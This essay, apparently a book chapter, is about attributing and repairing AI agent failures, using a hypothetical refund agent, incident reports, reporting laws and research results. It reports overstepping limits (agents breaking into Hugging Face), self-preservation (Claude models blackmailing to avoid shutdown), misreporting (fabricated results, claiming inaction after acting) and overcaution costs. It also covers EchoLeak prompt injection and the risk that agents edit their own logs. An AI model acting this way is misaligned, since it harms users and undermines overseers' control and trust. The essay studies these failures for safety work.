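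The agents were assigned to attack particular programs inside the test, so they were allowed to hack those programs but not Hugging Face. OpenAI had evidently not tested its containment against agents this capable. Agents also appear to have assumed, perhaps wrongly, that a grader would reject a correct answer obtained by an unintended route. Many of the tasks could not be solved as intended. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model.

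Correcting the assumption about the grader might have removed one reason for going further, but the agents would still have had no permission to break into another company. This therefore looks mostly like a disposition failure. The situation was also new, so the case, like Anthropic's incidents, has more than one cause. The verdict can't be very firm because outside investigators could not query the main model, and so could not rerun it with altered evidence.

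The table gives a verdict for each case, along with the evidence that would do most to test it.

| Case | Closest label | How firm | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian | Novel situation, plus a flaw in tracking | Firm on the omission | How often the software lost track of people in crosswalks |
| Cruise, dragging | Novel situation | Weak | How often it misclassified ordinary frontal impacts |
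| Waymo, towed truck | Novel situation | Moderate | Tests of vehicles towed at an angle |
| Waymo, school buses | Wrong knowledge | Firm on scope, weak on cause | Whether the cars detected the bus signals |
| Waymo, blackout | Novel situation for the fleet | Fairly firm | Plans for simultaneous requests for help |
| OpenAI's agents | Disposition | Moderate | Replays of the main model |

Most of the missing evidence is about normal operation and testing, not the incident itself. Even if a reconstruction of the Cruise crash established every movement of the car, we could still be unsure how the car handles an ordinary frontal collision.

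### 445 dives by an underwater robot

Famous accidents are a biased sample because failures become famous by causing serious harm. Routine operating records avoid some of that bias. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), analyzed reports on 445 dives by Sentry, an uncrewed vehicle that surveys the deep sea. The full set covers about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometers. After each dive, Sentry's operators write a paragraph about what they expected, what happened and why the dive ended.

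Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, including those that the robot or its operators put right.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from the plan, but mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

Of the 192 dives with a failure event, only 24 ended in an aborted mission. A reporting system that recorded only aborted missions would have missed seven out of eight of these dives.

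They describe each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The *cause* is hardware, software, the environment or human error. The *condition* covers whether the failure was constant or intermittent and which state of the robot or its surroundings it was connected with. It also covers whether the failure came before, during or after that state, and whether the connection was causal. The *effect* is an aborted mission, behavior that deviated from the plan, or degradation of the robot without any visible change in its behavior.

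Thierauf and Scheutz report that hardware faults were the most common cause, but that no cause accounted for a majority. They don't give a share for each cause, so we can't say how much more common hardware faults were than the others. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, assigned the labels. They fully agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers resolved the other 123 by hand.

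None of the four causes matches either of our labels. If a current pushes Sentry off course, the cause counts as "environment" whether the designers had never considered currents that strong or had given the robot a false model of them. Similarly, a badly tuned controller counts as "software" whether it fails in conditions its designers expected or in new ones.

The condition dimension would be more useful for attribution, but the records provide the least evidence about it. In one of the paper's examples, a sensor keeps failing partway through dives. The cause could be depth, since the robot is always deep by then, or a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time. A dive report would look the same either way, but a long dive in shallow water would separate the two explanations. Thierauf and Scheutz conclude that written reports are not enough to establish causes, which generally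 requires debugging access to the robot while it runs.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

For AI agents, the most detailed proposal comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, who adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They sort the causes of an incident into three types:

- **System factors** come from development and stay the same across uses. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions that a developer gives the agent, and *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools.
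- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague task, a tool that is unavailable, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out its choice incorrectly.

The types form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. In one example, a customer support agent usually gives good personalized advice because it can look up a customer's order history. Sometimes a limit on the number of lookups blocks it, and it gives generic advice instead. The blocked lookup is the contextual factor. An investigator who saw only the bad advice might have blamed the model.

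The finer categories in the paper's appendix can separate our two refund failures. The 14-day failure would come under "false or misleading training data", followed by an inference from an incorrect assumption. The marketplace failure fits "system prompt is underspecified", because nobody had told the agent about sellers' own policies. The gift-card mistake would be a content gap in training. These categories separate the failures better than most of the classifications in earlier sections, but they still don't record whether the designers had foreseen the situation. Instructions can be underspecified by oversight or because nobody knew that marketplace orders would exist.

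Ezell and colleagues then work out which records bear on which factors:

| Records to keep | Examples | Factors they help identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages read, written reasoning, actions, output of each software component | Mainly contextual factors and cognitive errors, with some system factors |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, test results, change logs, model version | Mainly system factors |
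| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, contents of a shopping cart before and after | Contextual factors |

For the 14-day failure, the activity log would show the agent applying 14 days but not where that number came from. To trace it, the investigator would need the training data or the change log, which the model's developer has but the shop usually doesn't. For the marketplace failure, the most useful document is probably the list of situations the shop tested before launch. Ezell and colleagues say developers should keep evaluation methods and results, which would preserve this evidence, although their list of factors has no category for the conclusion an investigator would draw from it.

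EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential information by sending an email containing hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Public descriptions leave two explanations open. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Only the second would suggest a problem of disposition. An investigator would need the model's written reasoning, and probably some replays of the incident, to choose between them.

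Existing public databases can't support this kind of analysis because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same driverless vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Without enough context, a database could record both as collisions with the same type of harm and the same technical cause, "distribution shift".

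### What reporting rules ask for

Governments have begun to require incident reports, and the rules differ in what triggers a report and how much it must contain about causes.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard. The OECD's common reporting framework, from February 2025, has 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the system's task. The criteria are designed to let countries compare incidents and spot trends, and are less useful for diagnosing why a system failed.

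Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. They must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

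That last rule addresses the conflict between fixing a dangerous fault at once and preserving the faulty version, which is the main piece of evidence. Waymo began updating its cars within days of the towed-truck crashes. This was good for safety, but an investigator who wanted to test the old software would then have depended on Waymo having kept a copy.

Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but it has little to apply to for now because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements it depends on. Those requirements will apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

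A separate reporting duty already covers the most capable general-purpose models. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, commits companies to reporting the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". At the time, the EU had not described how to conduct this analysis or what information to use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires the basic report to state the incident's cause.

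| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What it asks about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm, or plausible harm | None; voluntary | Little beyond context and system details |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Requires an investigation and protects evidence |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours | A short description |
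| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A short description |

Short deadlines suit an initial alert better than a finding of cause, since Anthropic's first diagnosis of its own incidents changed substantially over several weeks. After the incident in its July tests, the UK's AI Security Institute first reported what had happened and the immediate response, and an investigation of the models' alignment followed in October (AISI, 2026). A law that required a cause within 72 hours would probably produce many confident first guesses. A quick notice followed by a later report that can revise it would work better.

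The reporting thresholds also leave out a lot. AISI reports that its incident did no real-world harm, so under the OECD's definitions it was arguably a hazard rather than an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify only through the deception clause, if at all. No rule in the table would require the refund shop to report a wrongful refusal, so the shop will have to collect those cases itself. As with Sentry, the small failures are the ones that recur often enough to show a pattern.

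### Saving enough for a replay

A trace is enough for reading what happened, but a replay needs more. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the model and the system, settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the random seed. Investigators may also need the scaffolding code and access to the model itself. For the refund agent, the list would include:

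- the order record as it stood when the agent read it, including any blank fields;
- the version of the returns policy that the agent could search;
- the agent's instructions and the code that passed it the order;
- the model version, and some assurance that the supplier will keep it available.

The first item is easy to lose. If the shop adds a seller field to its database after the first complaints, every old order will show a seller. An investigator who replays the request with the updated record might see the agent pay correctly and conclude that the original refusal was a random error.

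For agents that work with files, the record should also include a copy of the file system. A transcript may show that an agent ran a command without showing what the command changed. Later steps depend on the changed files, so an investigator who restarts the run from step 50 without them is testing a different situation. Saving a copy before each risky action would take more storage than saving text, but it would let the investigator restart the run just before any of those actions.

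An investigation can also fail because the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. It had agreements with some approved customers to keep nothing. If a buyer disputed a refusal after six weeks, the supplier's default copy would already be deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that handle money or other sensitive matters. The main objection is privacy, because complete logs contain customers' messages and personal details. Limiting who can read the logs is a reasonable answer, but then fewer people can check the diagnosis.

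Outsiders sometimes can't identify the agent. The research organization Transluce publishes reports on agent activity that it and volunteers notice on the public internet. An October 2026 entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers through an unrelated web service, and lists both the model and the operator as unknown. Outsiders can't compare such an agent's behavior with its intended scope because they don't know who set that scope.

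### METR's call for root-cause investigations

On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (summarized in METR's *Updates*). According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and fabricated results.

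METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Some of its questions for investigators concern the behavior: which models took part, under what conditions, with what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Others concern the root cause, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the planned fix would address it.

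Investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests *ablation* tests, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data and see whether the behavior changes. This would be the most direct way to trace a false rule or a reckless tendency to its source, though retraining a large model is expensive. METR's questions are mainly about motives, so they suit disposition failures best. The same access would help investigators apply our two labels, because they can learn from staff what the designers foresaw and find a false rule in the training data.

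The first investigation after this call fell well short of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to review. If three people had divided the transcripts evenly, each would have had to read about 72 a day, and agents' transcripts can be very long.

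They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, including a model that had taken part in the break-in. Cotra told Axios that they didn't believe it had deceived them, but there was no way to confirm this. Even without intending to deceive, an AI reader that tends to excuse the same things as the agent it is reading about could describe a reckless action as an honest mistake, and so record a disposition failure as a wrong-knowledge failure. Using models from several companies and checking a random sample by hand would reduce that risk.

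The records may also need protection, because an agent with access to its own logs might edit them, and a replay from an edited log would test events that never happened. In October, METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

When access is voluntary, the company controls what investigators can see. Common Dreams reports that two writers, Arnold and Llerena, have proposed a US federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with outside experts such as METR. The proposal is based on the NTSB, which has subpoena powers. Aircraft operators must also preserve wreckage and records for it. For an AI agent, the equivalent of wreckage would be the model version, the transcripts and the file system. A company can delete all three in minutes,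 so a duty to preserve them would have to apply before anyone knows whether there will be an investigation.

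## Which fix does each diagnosis call for?

The table lists the repairs that address each likely cause. The last column gives a fault that those repairs would not fix.

| Cause | Repairs | In the refund shop | What stays broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel situation | Narrow the scope, add a fallback or let the agent ask for help; later, widen the specification and add data | Send marketplace orders to staff until the shop has a rule for them | A false rule that the agent applies to ordinary orders |
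| Wrong knowledge | Correct the data and retrain, edit the stored fact, supply the right fact by retrieval, or roll back to an earlier version | Show the agent the 30-day policy before each decision | The next situation that nobody foresaw |
| Missing knowledge in a foreseen situation | Retrieval or new training data | Add the gift-card policy | False beliefs about other orders |
| Knowledge present but unused | Change the prompt, allow more reasoning, or adjust the model's internal computation | Repeat the policy just before the agent decides | Facts the agent never learned |
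| Disposition | Change the training environments and rewards | Stop rewarding closed tickets | Gaps and errors in knowledge |

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) similarly maps agent failures to changes in an agent's scaffolding, including its instructions. Its "knowledge failures" cover only missing knowledge, so the map has no entry for the 14-day rule.

### Stopping, asking and widening the scope

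Narrowing the agent's scope is usually the quickest fix for a novel-situation failure. A few lines of code can send every order from an outside seller to a person, without any change to the model. But the code can only recognize those orders if the order record includes the seller. Otherwise, the shop would have to take a much larger group of decisions away from the agent, such as all refusals.

This handles only the novelty that the shop has already discovered. When something else new comes up, the agent itself needs to recognize that it should stop, and agents are not yet reliable at this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a single change makes acting wrong, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses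 gets no pairs right.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. They were no better at abstaining when the task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, than when they only had to write a report. Newer models may do better, but progress has been uneven. Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining from one generation to the next, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and abstained less well.

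Often the agent has the evidence it needs and carries on anyway. When the problem appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned the information that revealed it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-5.5 on impossible tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also declined for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents ask for missing information, and found that in 45% of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote that it was stuck but still submitted its work.

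Chen and Hayashi's team then tried to close the gap by changing the scaffolding. An automated search tested different prompts and stopping rules and kept the ones that scored best. When only correct stopping earned points, the score on the command-line tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%.

The results were much worse on new retail tasks, which are closer to the refund agent's work. The agent stopped correctly on 8 of 32 impossible tasks both before and after the search, but afterward it completed only 9 of 32 possible tasks, down from 19. A search that also rewarded completed work produced 10 correct stops and 19 completions. Each figure comes from one run per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 stops means little, but the drop from 19 completions to 9 is hard to dismiss. A shop that responds to every incident by telling its agent to be more careful could halve the number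 of tasks the agent completes without making it any safer.

Asking for help works better if the agent can ask in the middle of a task. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it had only the task description.

To fix the marketplace failure permanently, the shop has to widen the agent's specification. It has to decide how the agent should treat outside sellers' policies, give the agent access to those policies, and add marketplace orders to the tests. The shop has to make that decision before it prepares new training data, because until then nobody can label the examples correctly. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a paper on retraining small models after deployment, reports that training on labeled examples could not fix failures caused by inputs that violate the task's assumptions, such as questions with false premises.

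### Correcting a false belief

Correcting the training data and retraining removes a false rule at its source, but it is slow, and a shop that rents a model usually can't do it. Rolling back to an earlier version is fast, but it helps only if that version didn't have the error. A rollback would work if a model update introduced the 14-day rule, but not if the agent had the rule from the first day.

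The other options are to edit the fact inside the model or to supply the right fact as text when the agent needs it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Editing methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit change a small part of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. SCR, a simple retrieval method, leaves the weights unchanged and adds the relevant new facts to the prompt. The table gives scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

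| Method | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Unrelated facts | Consequences of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, single edits | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, many edits in a row | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43.0 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, many edits in a row | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval, single edits | 85.0 | 84.0 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
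| Retrieval, many edits in a row | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit cut the model's score on unrelated facts by about half, from an already low 15.5 to 8.0. Retrieval did better on every measure and did no damage to unrelated facts. Its main drawback is slower answers.

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A model's internal representation of its inputs varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the representation by c_k in direction k, the size of the shift relative to the normal variation is

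R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

Here n is the number of inputs sampled, and σ_k/√n is the usual size of the signal in that direction. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where the usual size is 5, but it is ten times the usual size where that size is 0.001. A small, well-targeted edit can therefore badly distort the weakest directions, and further edits add to the distortion. Ren and colleagues present this theory as a hypothesis. Larger values of R_k were associated with worse scores for ROME, but not clearly for AlphaEdit.

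One edit can ruin a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces such a collapse with ROME, in a case where the edited fact's subject was a single token (a word or part of one) at the start of the prompt.

Deleting the false rule instead of replacing it has side effects too. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. All eight also reduced accuracy on other topics, especially those closest to the target. Removing the 14-day rule this way might damage what the agent knows about other deadlines.

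A model can also repeat a corrected fact without relying on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave a 70-billion-parameter model false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and measured how deeply it adopted them:

- **Stating the fact in the prompt:** The model used it in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but often gave it up when another model argued against it.
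- **Editing the weights with AlphaEdit:** The model often repeated one aspect of the fact and failed to apply it elsewhere.
- **Training on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact:** The model usually applied the fact widely and defended it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

A refund window is an arbitrary number, so training on documents should be able to change it. Retrieval is still the better choice for most shops, because policies change often and anyone can update a document. But the debate result suggests that if the prompt says 30 days and the model has learned 14, a long argument with a customer might make the model revert to the old rule. Checking the date in ordinary code would avoid that.

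### Using what the model already knows

Giving a model more time to reason can help when it has the right knowledge but fails to use it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing answer. They then asked about the fact in several ways without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering without reasoning first.

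Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those it had not stored. Extra reasoning is therefore an easy fix to try first, and if it works, that is some evidence that the model had stored the knowledge. These were encyclopedia facts, however, and a model is much less likely to have stored one shop's returns policy.

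The shop should also repeat its policy right before the agent decides, because in the replays of Mythos 5's security incident, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

Changing a model's internal activity directly is less dependable. Simhi and colleagues corrected some errors this way on questions the model could answer. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that pushing activity along the direction a detector had used to spot false answers corrected no errors in any of seven models, at any of the six strengths tried on each. The models were small or old, and a different adjustment might have worked, but a signal that predicts an error may have no part in causing it. Such adjustments can also change many other behaviors, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict these changes.

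### Changing a learned tendency

Some older Claude models would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no tools to use. The researchers then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

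| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 near-copies of the tests, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar near-copies, in which the model also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Conversations advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations looked nothing like the tests, and their dataset was about a tenth the size of the near-copy dataset. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the failed test can make the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

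According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, acted on a real company's systems during a security exercise. The fix for blackmail evidently didn't prevent every kind of recklessness, and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 also needed training tasks with legitimate obstacles.

Variety seems to matter for other tendencies too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tuned each method on three to five benchmarks. For all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize. Most of the work used small models, but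 the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

To repair the agent that refunded a 45-day-old order to close a ticket, the shop's developer should build varied tasks in which the right action leaves the ticket open, such as requests with a missing receipt or an address that doesn't match. Adding more examples of 45-day-old orders would be a poor repair.

### Lessons from past incidents

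Training on past incidents can also fail to improve an agent's skills. In a small experiment in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on 253 successful investigations of cyberattacks. Accuracy hardly changed on the incidents in the training set, but on two held-out incidents it fell from 29% to 24% and from 36% to 9%. *Pioneer Agent* reports that performance usually improved over the first two to four rounds of retraining, then declined as the data became narrower.

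Written lessons are cheaper than retraining, but they don't guarantee that an agent won't repeat the same kind of mistake. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent worked through 500 tasks and received new lessons after its failures. Of 142 failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure. The study matched failures by their written descriptions, so some that matched may have had different causes, and it had no run without lessons for comparison.

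*Harness-R1* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, a model saw ten failures and wrote one change to an agent's scaffolding, which researchers applied to all the other tasks. These changes often helped, although the gains varied widely.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the shop's first complaints about wrongful refusals all come from marketplace buyers. Perhaps nobody planned for sellers' own policies, or perhaps the agent has a false 14-day rule that has also hurt ordinary customers, who didn't complain. The shop can either restrict the agent to non-marketplace orders or retrain it on the shop's policy. The costs below are invented, in thousands of dollars.

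| Repair | If the cause is novelty | If the cause is wrong knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 10 | 60 |
| Retrain | 40 | 10 |

If the agent has learned a false rule, restricting the agent leaves that rule active in ordinary cases. The marketplace complaints would stop, so the shop might think it had solved the problem while the agent kept refusing valid returns from everyone else. Retraining the agent when the real problem is an unfamiliar situation wastes money, and the marketplace refusals continue. It also wouldn't prepare the agent for the next unfamiliar case, such as the shop's first subscription orders. Waymo's school bus violations after its software update suggest that companies do misjudge repairs.

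If p is the probability that novelty is the cause, the expected costs are:

Restrict: 10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p

Retrain: 40p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 30p

Restricting is better only when p, the probability that novelty caused the failure, is above 0.625. At p = 0.6, restricting costs 30 on average and retraining costs 28, so a team that had to choose without a diagnosis should retrain, even though novelty is the more likely cause.

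Now suppose an investigator can identify either cause correctly 80% of the time, and the shop follows the diagnosis. The expected cost is

0.6 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60) = 17.6

The diagnosis saves 10.4, so the shop should be willing to spend up to that much on it. Even a diagnosis that was right only 55% of the time would save a little.

Following the same investigator's diagnosis could make things worse if the shop were already fairly sure that the cause was novelty. At p = 0.9, always restricting has an expected loss of 15, compared with 16.4 for following the diagnosis. Even after a verdict of "wrong knowledge", the probability of novelty would still be about 0.69, so the shop should restrict anyway.

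### Acting before the diagnosis

The shop could also send every refusal to staff while it investigates. Suppose this pause costs 5, whatever the cause. Pausing and then following the 80% diagnosis costs 22.6, still less than the 28 for the best blind choice. The pause works equally well against both causes, so the shop can start it before knowing which one is responsible. This is the main argument for using attribution to guide the repair but not requiring it before responding.

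The argument holds for a pause that people impose from outside, but someone still has to notice the problem first, and the 14-day failure gives little warning. The shop must also decide how much to pause. Stopping only marketplace decisions is cheaper, but it assumes the marketplace is the cause. Without a diagnosis, it is safer to pause every kind of decision the fault might affect.

It also matters when and how an agent stops. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, seven of the models canceled a traveler's flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping at that point leaves the traveler without a seat. In 17.8% of the runs in which a model should have abstained, it withheld the action but never clearly reported this, so a customer might wait for days without knowing anything was wrong. In another 2.6%, the model acted and then reported that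 it hadn't. Waymo's cars had a similar problem when they stopped in intersections during the San Francisco blackout. The safe way to stop depends on the task, and designers have to work it out in advance, even if they don't need to know why the agent will fail.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, worries about agents that decide for themselves when to call a person. His *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) responds to a proposal by Boris Tane, the founder of a company that builds such tools. Tane wants AI agents to respond first when a computer system breaks down, and to alert an engineer only when they meet something "genuinely novel". Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he fears that agents will one day attempt a repair that makes a complicated breakdown worse, and call for help only after several failures. The engineers would then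 have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents kept trying.

Tane's rule requires an agent to tell a novel situation from a familiar one, but an agent with a false belief about the cause of a breakdown would think the situation was familiar and carry on. Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, though some evidence supports the part about repeated attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that a record of a failed tool call made six small models more likely to issue the same call again. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The largest of these models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so agents built on larger models may not have this problem.

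A better rule would work even when the agent doesn't recognize that it is stuck. The scaffolding could alert a person after two failed repairs or before any irreversible action, and the engineers could keep the ability to revoke the agent's permissions immediately. In one of Chen and Hayashi's experiments, the scaffolding recorded a stop on 53 of 64 impossible tasks. They gave the agent no credit for these stops, which is right for a test of the agent's judgment. But for a shop that wants to prevent harm, it doesn't matter whether the agent or the scaffolding triggers the stop.
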